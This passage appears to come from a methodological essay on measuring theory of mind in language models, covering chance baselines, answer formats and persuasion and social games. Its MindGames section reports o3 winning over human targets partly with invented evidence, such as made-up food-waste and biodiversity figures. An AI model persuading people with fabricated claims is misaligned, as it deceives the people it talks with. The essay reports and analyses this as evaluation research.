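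Suppose a persuader wins 70 per cent of 1,000 games against simulated targets. The evaluator draws 100 of these games at random and repeats them with people as targets. The persuader won 72 of these games against simulated targets but wins 55 against people. The simplest correction subtracts the 17-point difference from 70, which gives an estimated win rate of 53 per cent against people. Simulation reduces the number of human partners needed, but the evaluator still needs some, and the correction works only if they are like the people the claim is about.

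For many tests, a better compromise is to keep the programmed decision rule and use a language model only to word the replies. The evaluator can still calculate which disclosures will work, but has to check that the new wording doesn't reveal extra information.

### The case for a strict target

Moore and colleagues accept that their target is unlike a person, but argue that this is necessary to rule out rhetoric as the explanation for a win. They compare their game to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Few people need to do this, but psychologists learn about the mind from how hard it is. This is Mook's defence of artificial experiments, and it works well for the rule that only facts can change the target's choice.

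The defence is weaker for the rule that the target volunteers nothing, because a target that objected to unwelcome facts would be just as immune to flattery. Moore and colleagues could reply that planning theory of mind includes noticing what one doesn't know and asking about it, and that a more talkative target would remove the need to do so. That is fair, but it narrows the conclusion, since a model that fails in HIDDEN may still plan well with a partner that talks normally.

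A test can also isolate an ability without using a naive target. The more advanced opponents that Xie and colleagues used try to anticipate the model, but the researchers still know what these opponents believe in every round. In both tests, the evaluator has an exact record of what is in the target's mind and a control condition that gives this information to the model. A test with a suspicious target could have both. The target might, for instance, ask about any proposal the persuader hasn't mentioned by the fourth message, and the evaluator could still calculate which games the persuader can win.

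## Small option sets: chance, elimination and hints

The MindGames target chooses among three proposals, and every game is built so that a persuader loses if it discloses nothing or everything. A persuader with no insight therefore does not necessarily have a one-in-three chance of winning. The chance baseline depends on which strategy the evaluator assumes such a persuader follows, as well as on the number of options.

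### Chance in MindGames

Moore and colleagues derived their baseline from a persuader that discloses facts at random. It draws *n* facts and may draw the same one more than once. The target already knows five of the nine facts, so repeating those changes nothing. Of the other four, two are helpful, and the target must learn both. The remaining two are harmful, and the calculation treats a game as lost if the persuader discloses either.

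The probability of never drawing a harmful fact is (7/9)ⁿ. That leaves seven facts to draw from. The probability of missing a given helpful fact is then (6/7)ⁿ, and the probability of missing both is (5/7)ⁿ. Subtracting (6/7)ⁿ once for each helpful fact counts the draws that miss both twice, so the formula adds them back once:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

| Facts drawn | Probability of winning |
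|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.6% |
| 6 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 6.5% |
| 12 | 3.4% |

The persuader usually misses a helpful fact if it makes few draws, and usually reveals a harmful one if it makes many. Six draws is the best compromise and gives the 7.5 per cent that Moore and colleagues report.

A persuader that never repeats itself does only slightly better. Nine facts make 126 different sets of four. A winning set contains both helpful facts and two of the five that the target already knows. There are 10 such sets, so the probability of winning is 10/126, or 7.9 per cent. The probability is the same for sets of five and lower for all other sizes.

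The assumption about harmful facts makes a bigger difference. In the game worked through earlier, one of B's two hidden strengths does no harm if it is revealed after the target has moved to A, because the target keeps its choice in a tie. If the persuader names six different facts at random, one per message, 5 of the 84 possible sets contain both helpful facts and no harmful one. Another 20 contain both helpful facts and one harmful one, which comes after both helpful ones a third of the time. The persuader therefore wins at least (5 + 20/3)/84 of the time, or 13.9 per cent. This exceeds even the rounded baseline of 10 per cent that Moore and colleagues used in their tests of o1-preview and o3. In other games, a single harmful fact may be enough to prevent a win, so the average over all 100 could be lower.

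Some strategies that ignore the target's mind do much better than random disclosure. For example, the persuader could toss a coin to pick one rival proposal, disclose everything about that rival and its own proposal, and never mention the third. In the worked game, this wins whenever the coin picks C, which is half the time, without asking the target anything. It would fail in a game where a hidden fact counts against A, so it may do worse over the full set. But people won only 29 per cent of their games in HIDDEN, so their results should be compared with those of such strategies. Since the target is a program, an evaluator can write half a dozen of them, run each through all 100 games and use the best result as the baseline.

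### Scoring matched pairs

Many spectator tests offer only two answers. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from nine theory-of-mind tests, four of which use two answers throughout. Guessing scores 50 per cent on such tests, but some fixed habits can produce the same score. For example, a model that always names the marble's real location gets every true-belief story right and every false-belief story wrong, so it also scores 50 per cent if half the stories are of each kind.

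Paired scoring separates them. The model gets credit only if it answers both the true-belief and the false-belief version of the same story correctly.

| Strategy | Single items | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 25% |
| Always name the real location | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the starting location | 50% | 0% |
| Name the real location only if the story mentions that the character saw the move | 100% | 100% |

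The last row is the BigToM shortcut described earlier, which pairing can't catch.

These habits still work when the list includes more wrong answers. HiToM, the test of beliefs about beliefs, offers 15 answers, so a blind guess succeeds 6.7 per cent of the time. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined HiToM's 120 questions about what a single character believes. In half of them, the right answer was the object's real location, so a model that ignored belief and always gave the real location would score 50 per cent.

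In HiToM's questions about chains of four beliefs, 85 per cent of correct answers match either the real location or the answer to a shorter chain. No single rule would score 85 per cent, because the matching answer varies from question to question. But a model that follows only part of the chain will often still answer correctly.

Scoring questions in pairs can also change how models compare. On the reworded ToMi stories described earlier, o1-preview led GPT-4o by about 8 points overall, although it did badly on true beliefs and GPT-4o did badly on false ones. If each true-belief question were paired with a false-belief one, o1-preview would pass 36 per cent of pairs and GPT-4o between 20 and 39 per cent, based on the models' separate scores for each kind of question, so o1-preview's lead could disappear.

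Stricter scoring also magnifies the effect of occasional mistakes. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would pass 81 per cent of pairs but only 19 per cent of Kosinski's tasks, which require 16 right answers each. A low score on such sets may therefore mean that the model is unreliable rather than incapable, and single-item scores help distinguish the two.

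### EAST, a coordination game with four words

Chance is harder to define when the right answer depends on what somebody else chooses. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a game with this property, called the Epistemic (A)symmetry Schelling Task (EAST). A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to choose it.

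Two copies of the same model play together. Each is given a profession and the same four words, in its own random order, and they win if they choose the same word. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers decided in advance which word good reasoning should lead to:

| Condition | Who knows the other's profession | Intended word |
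|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both | stitches |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor | scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither | bicycle |

The instructions also tell both players who knows what. For example, the surgeon in the asymmetric condition learns that its partner knows its profession.

Two players choosing at random from four words will both pick a given word 1 time in 16 (1/4 × 1/4), and will match on some word 1 time in 4. A match on "fabric" wins the game but isn't the intended outcome in any condition, so Rocca and colleagues report intended and other matches separately.

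In the symmetric condition, neither player's choice reveals much about theory of mind. "Stitches" is the only word that fits both professions, and a model can find it by word association, as Rocca and colleagues point out.

In the asymmetric condition, the tailor's choice is the informative one, because the surgeon can arrive at "scalpel" by picking the word that suits its own profession. The tailor has to pass over both "fabric" and "stitches", because the surgeon doesn't know that its partner sews. A tailor that always picked its partner's word would also choose "scalpel", but it would do the same in the symmetric condition, where it should choose "stitches". The best evidence is therefore a tailor that switches from "stitches" to "scalpel" when it learns that the surgeon doesn't know its profession.

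This also affects the baseline. If the surgeon always picks its own word and the tailor guesses, they both choose "scalpel" 25 per cent of the time. Most of the 14 models in the study reached the intended word in about 20 to 30 per cent of asymmetric games. That is above the 1 in 16 expected if both players guess, but no better than when only the tailor guesses. Most of the failures were the tailor's.

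Both choices are informative in the zero-knowledge condition, since each player has to pass over its own word. However, "bicycle" is also the odd one out on the list. This appears as a reason for choosing it in one model's written reasoning, alongside a correct remark about what the partner didn't know. An evaluator could guard against this by scoring the three conditions as a matched set. The list stays the same while the intended word changes, so a pair that always picks the odd one out would pass one condition and fail the other two.

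Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the intended word in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game. In the zero-knowledge games, even it did poorly unless prompted to think about what each player knew. Most of the other models succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of these games with that prompt and in almost none with the two plainer prompts. Each model played 90 games, only ten for each combination of condition and prompt.

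Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead should be interpreted with some caution. The same model wrote the scenarios and may more easily recover word associations it supplied itself. It also judged the written reasoning, and Rocca and colleagues haven't yet measured how well its judgements agree with people's. Two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words. No people have played the game, so nobody knows whether two strangers would settle on "bicycle".

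### When the menu supplies the missing idea

A list of options can also tell a model what to consider. To investigate why models failed in HIDDEN, Moore and colleagues ran four altered versions of the game with language models as persuaders:

- One replaces the other player with an automated screening system and the policies with experiments on rare metals. Its instructions avoid words such as "think" and "believe".
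- Another adds a hint that the persuader might ask what the target likes and what it knows.
- A third begins with a complete example of a winning game, in which the persuader asks first and then discloses only what is needed.
- The last replaces free text with a menu. On each turn, the model may ask what the target likes, what it knows or which proposal it prefers, disclose facts, or do any combination of these.

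O1-preview won about 20 per cent of its games in the ordinary version of HIDDEN, by the count used in this comparison. It won 12 of 20 games (60 per cent) after seeing the example and 16 of 20 (80 per cent) with the menu. The score with the menu was about the same as its score in REVEALED. Twenty games per altered version are too few to show that the menu helps more than the example, but the rise from 20 to 80 per cent is too large to explain by chance.

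The menu seems to have supplied the idea of asking, but it must also have helped in other ways, because Moore and colleagues found that the plain hint, which contained the same idea, didn't improve performance. The menu's instructions give an example of every move and its reply, turn likes and dislikes into numbers, and explain how the target breaks ties. The menu also bypasses the GPT-4o classifier, which sometimes misclassifies free text. A menu of twenty moves with only three questions would test the role of the idea more cleanly, because it would keep the format but suggest asking much less strongly.

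The models that don't reason at length also asked more questions in the altered versions, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often, so asking was not enough by itself. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu.

The free-text score is the right one for a claim that a model will think of asking, while the menu score suits a claim that it can plan well once asking is an obvious option. For some products the menu is more realistic, because a company that builds an agent usually gives it a list of tools, and one of them may be labelled "ask the user".

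Text attached to the answers can also act as a hint. Chung and colleagues studied Jev, a model that picks one of the listed options and gives a probability for each, instead of writing a reply. They took questions Jev had previously answered correctly and attached one reason to the right answer and another to a wrong one. With each reason next to the answer it supported, Jev scored 99.0 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent without reasons. Swapping the two reasons cut its score to 25.3 per cent. Neutral text left the score almost unchanged, so the extra words alone didn't cause the fall.

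Matching reasons also raised Jev's score from 10.0 to 71.0 per cent on questions that it had previously got wrong. Those questions left a lot of room for improvement, however, and in a separate experiment on 2,958 other questions, matching reasons raised its accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. An evaluator who writes a helpful explanation beside each option may still be partly testing whether the model relies on the explanations.

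### Multiple choice against free answers

The most direct way to measure what a list of answer options contributes is to ask the same questions without it. You et al. did this with 900 questions from their benchmark, HopToM. A typical question has the form "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" If Amy and Ben watched the cake move together, the answer is where the cake is now. In 500 of the questions, every extra character in the chain brings in a different event, which rules out this shortcut. The other 400 are controls that allow simpler solutions.

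The multiple-choice version lists the right answer, five wrong ones taken from the story, and "I don't know", which is never correct. The last column of the table shows what each model would score if it again got right every question it had answered correctly in the free-response version and guessed at random among the seven options on the rest.

| Model | Free answers | Seven options | Free answers plus guessing |
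|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% | 45.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 went from last place to first when it was given answer options. Guessing can't explain a gain of 58 points, and neither can the lack of written reasoning alone in the free-answer version. When You and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning without options, Claude scored 59.6 per cent on the 500 harder questions, compared with 89.2 per cent with the options. The options may have helped it eliminate answers or shown it what kind of answer was expected.

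Gemini's gain is about what guessing would produce, but that doesn't prove it guessed. The wrong options can include the object's real location and the answers to shorter chains, so a model that makes one of these mistakes can still pick its wrong answer from the list. This may be why GPT-6 Sol gained so little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with options, mostly on the controls.

You and colleagues also tested two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by blocking each model's access to the paragraph that settles the answer and measuring how far the probability of its original answer fell. When Qwen answered correctly without options, that probability typically fell by a factor of more than 200,000. With options, the factor was about 55, and for the longest chains with options it was only about 3. The researchers consider this consistent with elimination, since those answers depended much less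 on the decisive paragraph, but lucky guesses would produce the same pattern. Both models also favoured option A, although the right answers were spread evenly across the letters.

In another study, options seem to have lowered scores instead of raising them. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the options from HiToM, and the scores of two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, rose markedly. The researchers conclude that the models had been matching options to the story instead of working out the answer.

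Another possible explanation is that some models ran out of space comparing 15 options before they could answer. The study generally limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly where such a limit would cut off a response in English. Forcing Qwen to stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer also raised its score, which fits this explanation. Either way, no fixed correction can turn a multiple-choice score into a free-answer score.

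An evaluator can test whether the options give away the answer by showing them to the model without the story. A score well above chance would mean that the options contain a cue. Replacing the right answer with "none of these" on some items would make elimination harder to rely on.

### What free answers cost

Free answers avoid these hints but are harder to mark. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3 per cent used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Exact matching works for a letter or a single word, but would mark "in Sally's basket" wrong if the answer key has "the basket". The review recommends testing how format requirements affect scores and checking any program that extracts answers from a model's text.

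*TactfulToM* (2025), a benchmark about white lies, matches each free answer to the closest option on a list in three ways: comparing numerical representations of meaning, counting shared words, and having a language model judge. Counting shared words cannot distinguish "the basket, not the box" from "the box, not the basket". Matching every answer to an option also brings back a chance baseline, because even an irrelevant reply gets matched to one. The benchmark's main results use multiple-choice and list questions instead, because chance levels differ between formats.

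Asking the model to choose a reason as well as an answer is a possible compromise. With four answers and four reasons, there are 16 combinations, so a blind guess gets both right only 6.25 per cent of the time, and a program can still do the marking. Chung and colleagues tried this with eight models. Jev got both parts right 78.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Luna 77.6 per cent. However, 7.5 per cent of Jev's attempts failed or gave an invalid output, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of GPT-5.6-Luna's. Counting those attempts as wrong is reasonable for a product that needs a usable answer every time. An evaluator making a claim about social reasoning should report them separately, because a badly formatted reply is not evidence of poor social reasoning.

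## What happens when control is relaxed

In their February 2026 follow-up, Moore and colleagues replaced the programmed target in MindGames with people, which directly tested whether findings about a programmed partner carry over. In REVEALED, o3 was still more persuasive than humans, but the human lead in HIDDEN, which the claim about planning theory of mind depends on, disappeared.

### From a program to people

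In Experiment 2, a person replaced the program as the target. The researchers gave each target the facts that the program would have known and a set of values to adopt, such as liking safety, disliking fast development and not caring about public trust. Targets chose a proposal before the first message and again at the end. They earned a dollar if their final choice was the best one for their assigned values, and persuaders earned a dollar for each success. The 152 participants each played up to five games, as a persuader, as a target for a human persuader, or as a target for o3. They learned only afterwards whether they had faced a person or a model.

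In Experiment 3, with 79 participants, the targets kept their own values. They first said in a survey whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same. The researchers converted these answers to +1, −1 or 0 and picked a game that matched the answers. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target | Persuader | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|
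| Program (Experiment 1) | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program (Experiment 1) | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values (Experiment 2) | People | 34% of 44 games | 35% of 62 |
| Person with assigned values (Experiment 2) | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| Person with own values (Experiment 3) | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |
| Person with own values (Experiment 3) | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |

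In REVEALED, o3 did significantly better than people in both new experiments (p = 0.005 and p = 0.013). In HIDDEN, its leads of 17 and 6 points were not significant (p = 0.103 and p = 0.582). Moore and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that language models outperformed people "across all conditions", which overstates these results. In the current abstract, they claim significance only for REVEALED.

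By then the researchers had lowered the chance baseline in HIDDEN from 10 to 7.5 per cent, and both kinds of persuader beat it. Seeing the target's values and knowledge helped o3 significantly in Experiment 3 but not in Experiment 2, and didn't help people significantly in either experiment.

A non-significant difference in a small experiment is weak evidence that the human lead has gone. The change between experiments is more informative. People were 23 points ahead of o3 with the program and 17 points behind with human targets. This swing of 40 points is roughly 3.6 standard errors if all games are treated as independent. Games by the same person are not independent, so that figure is somewhat too high, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. It remains unclear whether humans or o3 are better at persuading people in HIDDEN.

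### What the program would have chosen

To find out why o3 improved so much, Moore and colleagues worked out which proposal the programmed target would have chosen after hearing the facts each persuader disclosed in Experiment 2.

| Persuader and condition | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the program |
|---|---|---|
| People, HIDDEN | 34% | 2% |
| People, REVEALED | 35% | 0% |
| o3, HIDDEN | 51% | 2% |
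| o3, REVEALED | 66% | 17% |

In HIDDEN, o3 won 22 of its 43 games with people but would have won only one with the program. The persuaders' choice of facts therefore explains very few of their wins.

People may volunteer information, which would help explain how o3 could win half its HIDDEN games against people while asking only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 against the program. Such hints may have helped o3 frame its arguments, but they can't account for most of the wins by themselves. If o3 had used them to pick the right facts, the same facts would have worked on the program too.

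Ties probably explain more, because the program keeps its earlier choice when two proposals are equally good, while a person may be happy to oblige the persuader. Over the whole experiment, people chose as the program would have in 61 per cent of games. In another 20 per cent, they chose differently, but the two proposals were equally good on the facts disclosed. In the remaining 19 per cent, the person picked a proposal that was better than the program's choice once all the facts were known.

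Persuaders won 82 of the 184 games in the analysis and would have won about 8 with the program as the target. The difference is 40 per cent of all games, close to the 39 per cent in which people and the program chose differently. If these are largely the same games, ties account for roughly half of the extra wins. The tie rule isn't part of being rational, because a rational target could just as well settle a tie the other way.

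Moore and colleagues also argue from these figures that human error doesn't explain o3's success, since people almost never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen. This argument is weaker than it looks because they judge the choice by facts that the target may not have heard. In the game worked through earlier, A is worth 1 and C is worth 0 once everything is known. A target who switches to A because the persuader sounds confident will do better than the program by luck.

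Rhetoric plausibly explains many of the remaining wins, and some of it was invented evidence. In one HIDDEN game about school lunches, the target first stated a preference for A. The model replied that A's wider menu would cause 15–20 per cent food waste and cancel out the savings. The game contains no information about waste, but the target eventually switched to B. In Experiment 3, o3 told a target concerned about the oceans that B would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 per cent, although the game doesn't specify the size of any effect. The program would have ignored both claims.

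The researchers suggest that o3 may also have won by flooding its partners with information. In Experiment 2, its messages in HIDDEN averaged 254 characters, compared with 88 for people's messages. However, the researchers' own statistical analysis gives little support to this idea. The number of facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment, and longer messages were associated with fewer wins in Experiment 2. Since o3 wrote nearly all the long messages, this analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of length from the effect of being o3.

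Changes in the targets' values can explain little in Experiment 2, where targets were playing a role and earned money for sticking to it. Such changes could matter more in Experiment 3. In that experiment, o3 won 66 per cent of its games across both conditions and would have won 12 per cent with the program. This 54-point gap is only slightly larger than the 49-point gap in Experiment 2. Repeating the survey after the conversation would show whether the targets' values had changed.

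The re-scoring also has a weakness, because it relies on GPT-4o to recognise disclosures. In the small check described earlier, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages that contained one. A persuader facing the program can see from the reply that a fact has not registered and repeat it, but gets no such signal when facing a person. If the two necessary facts came in separate messages and GPT-4o missed each with a probability of 24 per cent, it would register both only 58 per cent of the time. The true figure for o3 in HIDDEN might then be about 4 per cent instead of 2, still far below 51 per cent.

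### The games left out

Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice was not the best one for its values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in Experiment 2 and 224 of 370 in Experiment 3. The rule is reasonable, because a target who has misread the instructions is a poor test of persuasion. But it keeps only people who first chose what the program would have chosen, and the experiments were meant to test what happens with partners unlike the program.

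The number of exclusions also casts doubt on the survey in Experiment 3. A target choosing at random among three proposals would pick the expected one a third of the time. Targets picked it in 39 per cent of games, and those who were about to meet o3 picked it in only 25 per cent. The values inferred from the survey were therefore a poor guide to what people chose, even before anyone had tried to persuade them, and the re-scoring of Experiment 3 depends on them.

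After the exclusions, only 18 games remained in the REVEALED condition for o3 in Experiment 3. The model won 17 of them, and one more loss would have lowered its score from 94 to 89 per cent.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with the excluded games put back, and two findings from Experiment 3 were no longer significant: that o3 did better in REVEALED than in HIDDEN, and that it gained more from REVEALED than people did. The paper's discussion mentions only these two changes, but its results table shows a third. The comparison between o3 and people in HIDDEN went from p = 0.582 to p = 0.007 in o3's favour, and it stayed significant after a correction for testing seven predictions. In Experiment 2, the same comparison went from p = 0.103 to p = 0.048, but did not stay significant after the correction. So whether o3 is better than people in HIDDEN depends on which games are counted.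 Counting all of them also has a drawback, because some targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

Two smaller problems concern the participants. The researchers collected 422 games, but 79 people playing at most five games each could have filled the target's seat in no more than 395. The 79 may include only the people whose games remained after the exclusions. In one conversation from Experiment 3, the messages attributed to a human persuader also read very much like o3's. If some participants had a chatbot write their messages, the human scores partly reflect the chatbot's performance.

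### Persuasion without planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They reason that o3 showed no sign of this ability with the program in HIDDEN, but later persuaded people.

The re-scoring strongly supports one part of this conclusion, that a persuader can win the game against people without working out which facts will change their choice. A high success rate with human targets is therefore poor evidence of planning theory of mind for o3 or any other persuader.

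It doesn't follow that o3 lacks the ability. The human persuaders would have won 2 per cent of their HIDDEN games and none of their REVEALED games with the program, which is no better than o3's 2 and 17 per cent. Yet people had won 29 per cent of HIDDEN games when they actually faced the program. A persuader who hears "OK, I'm good with C" has no reason to disclose a second fact. The re-scoring therefore measures what the conversation required of persuaders, which may be far less than they could have done. The researchers accept this for people, who they think save effortful reasoning about minds for when they need it. For o3, the evidence of a missing ability still comes entirely from Experiment 1, with all the alternative explanations that apply there.

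The researchers offer a narrower reading, in which o3 can calculate which facts will change the target's choice but is poor at finding out the target's state of mind. On this reading, a talkative human partner makes up for the weakness by volunteering that information. But o3 made little use of its skill at calculation with people. In REVEALED it won 65 per cent of its games with the program, yet the facts it disclosed to people would have changed the program's choice only 17 per cent of the time. It may have relied on argument because argument was working, or it may have needed the program to confirm each fact.

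A reader could also object that o3 did respond to what its partners were thinking. When the target in the school-lunch game pointed out that A also helped animals and gave pupils more choice, o3 agreed that choice was appealing but argued that too much of it would lead to waste. On this view, o3 had at least registered the target's concern and answered it. Moore and colleagues would attribute this to associations between familiar objections and replies. The conversations alone can't show which explanation is right.

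The 6 per cent that o3 scored with the program in HIDDEN would have badly misled a company that wanted to know whether it could talk customers into a decision, and the 51 per cent would have been just as misleading to a researcher who wanted to know whether o3 reasons about minds.

### The same beliefs as questions and as actions

Replacing the program with people changed many features of the game at once. In June 2026, Slater and colleagues made a more limited change. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM (NCP stands for "non-conversational planning"), uses the reversed Sally story mentioned earlier, in which the model has to bring about a belief. Each task also has a spectator version that tests the same beliefs.

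One goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while she believes the laptop is in the break room. In the action version, the model can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. In the question version, the model reads a story that ends this way and says where Olivia is, where the laptop is, and where she thinks it is. It passes only if every answer is right.

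The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each in five places: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. That makes 600 tasks, of which 440 involve at least one false belief. The table gives results on those 440 for the four stronger models.

| Model | Passed as questions | Passed as actions | Passed only as questions | Passed only as actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
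| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 238 tasks | 16 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 222 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 172 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 62 | 74 |

The two formats rank these models in opposite orders. Someone choosing a model by its question score would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the worst of the four at acting. The question scores are close together, and the two Claude models differ by a single task, so the exact order on questions means little. But GPT-5 passed more than twice as many action tasks as Gemini, which the question scores did not predict.

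Question scores were still useful for spotting weak models. Two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, passed at most 10 per cent of the false-belief tasks as questions and almost none as actions. But they passed 88 and 86 per cent of the true-belief tasks as actions, compared with 64 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that simply moves everything into place while everyone watches would show this pattern, because it would create true beliefs easily and false ones hardly ever.

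Each set of questions is paired with an action task, so the researchers could also check whether failing the questions predicts failing the task. It did to some extent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed 53 per cent of the action tasks overall but 69 per cent of those whose questions it had also failed. For GPT-5 the figures were 20 and 27 per cent, so failing the questions only weakly predicted failing the task.

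Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs from the others. They suggest that models trained to work as agents may do better on problems presented as actions. The two versions also differ in ways unrelated to theory of mind. A model that acts can choose the simplest route to the goal, whereas a model that answers questions has to follow whatever story the program produced. The researchers also allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning at each step, so a task with many steps may have given a model more room to reason.

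The comparison with people also depends on the format. Forty people each did 15 of the 600 tasks, with one person per task. They passed 55 per cent of the false-belief tasks, well below GPT-5's rate. But they worked with a picture of the rooms and dragged the characters around, while the models worked in text. The researchers had first tried a text version with people and dropped it because they did unexpectedly badly. Participants also had to pass two simple practice tasks. GPT-5 therefore outperformed people who had passed this screening and used an easier display.

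There is only thin evidence for the researchers' claim that the models were more sensitive than people to where a task was set. Across the five places, the standard deviation of scores on false beliefs was about 4 points for GPT-5 and about 2 for people. With 88 tasks in each place, chance alone would produce a spread of around 4 points for GPT-5. However, an analysis of all the models together found that tasks set at the wedding reception were somewhat harder than those set in the government building, and tasks set in the hotel were somewhat easier.

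The obedient characters in these tasks are as idealised as the MindGames target. In a real office, Olivia might refuse to leave the break room, or a colleague might text her about the laptop. Slater and colleagues favour a "bottom-up" approach, which starts with simple, well-controlled tasks like these and adds one demand after another.

### Do game rankings carry over?

Researchers can also test many kinds of interaction at once by having language models play one another. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), first released in August 2026, did this with 22 games. Some are repeated choices such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and others involve bargaining, bluffing or voting players out. Six are hidden-role games, such as Werewolves, in which players have to discover who is secretly working against them. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to judge the conversations. Ten models, the smallest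 of which was Qwen3-1.7B, played 4,588 games in total. The strongest was GPT-5-mini, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

The researchers summarised 18 of the games with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference *d* between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GPT-5-mini was rated 1122 and Qwen3-1.7B was rated 922. This 200-point difference means that GPT-5-mini should beat Qwen3-1.7B about 76 per cent of the time.

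The next table shows how closely the rankings of ten models in three groups of games match their rankings on other tests. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, while ToMBench and FANToM are spectator tests of theory of mind.

| Games | MMLU-Pro | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
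| Repeated choices | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Bargaining and trading | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The results from hidden-role games support spectator tests, because models that answered questions about minds well also tended to win. But MMLU-Pro, which doesn't specifically test reasoning about other minds, predicts these results almost as well. Larger models may simply be better at both. Controlling for MMLU-Pro partly allows for this, and the correlation between ToMBench and the hidden-role ranking, calculated from the published scores, is still about 0.7. With only ten models, this only hints at a link specific to reasoning about minds. ToMBench did not predict performance in bargaining and trading.

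The results for keeping secrets are clearer. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and must show that they know it without revealing it to the one player who doesn't. In Spyfall, the secret is a location. How well models kept these secrets correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with tests of general ability. Someone drawing up a nomological network would hope to find this pattern. Such results can depend heavily on scoring, however. The correlation between ConfAIde, a test of respect for privacy, and secret keeping in Chameleon was −0.32 under the standard scoring and 0.37 when He and colleagues scored only the reply that the model wrote for its character.

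A random fifth of the games ranks the models in almost the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.94. This shows only that the researchers played enough of these particular games, and a different choice of games could still give a different order. The ranking from bargaining and trading has a correlation of just 0.04 with the overall ranking. Those two games rank the models less reliably, which explains part of the mismatch, but noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.82.

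A model can also do well in a game because it plays part of it badly. Qwen3-1.7B finished last overall but first in Insider, a game in which players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions and then vote on which of them knew it from the start. Qwen3-1.7B voted for the right player 75 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 25 per cent for random guessing. Its questions were so poor that the insider usually had to name the word, which gave the insider away. GPT-5-mini asked good questions, so a correct guess from any player did not look suspicious. Using these votes to measure skill at detecting deception would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

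A model's results also depend on its opponents. GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of its games as werewolves against the other models but 37 per cent against copies of itself. No people took part, and He and colleagues say their correlations don't establish that these skills transfer to interactions with humans.

### Relaxing one feature at a time

When human targets replaced the MindGames program, the tie rule changed, and so did the target's replies, its openness to rhetoric and even the wording of some attributes. The scores alone can't reveal which change mattered most. An evaluator who wants to know can go through them in order:

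1. Choose one feature of the controlled test and change only that.
2. Before running the new version, write down the result that each explanation predicts, including roughly how large the change should be.
3. Use the same games or stories in both versions, and keep at least one measure that means the same thing in each.
4. Apply the same rule for excluding data to both versions, and report the results with and without it.

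For MindGames in HIDDEN, the sequence might look like this:

| Change | What a large rise in success would suggest |
|---|---|
| The program states its preferences in its first reply | The persuader could use this information but had not asked for it |
| The program settles ties in the persuader's favour | The tie rule was costing the persuader many games |
| The program objects to unwelcome facts | The persuader was relying on normal feedback |
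| A person reads only the facts disclosed, then chooses | People weigh the same facts differently from the program |
| A person reads the persuader's full messages, then chooses | Wording, argument or invented detail also persuades |

The first three changes each start from the original program and require no human participants. The last two reuse recorded conversations, so the persuader's behaviour stays the same and only the reader differs. The evaluator can then run a live conversation with a person, already knowing roughly how much each part contributes.

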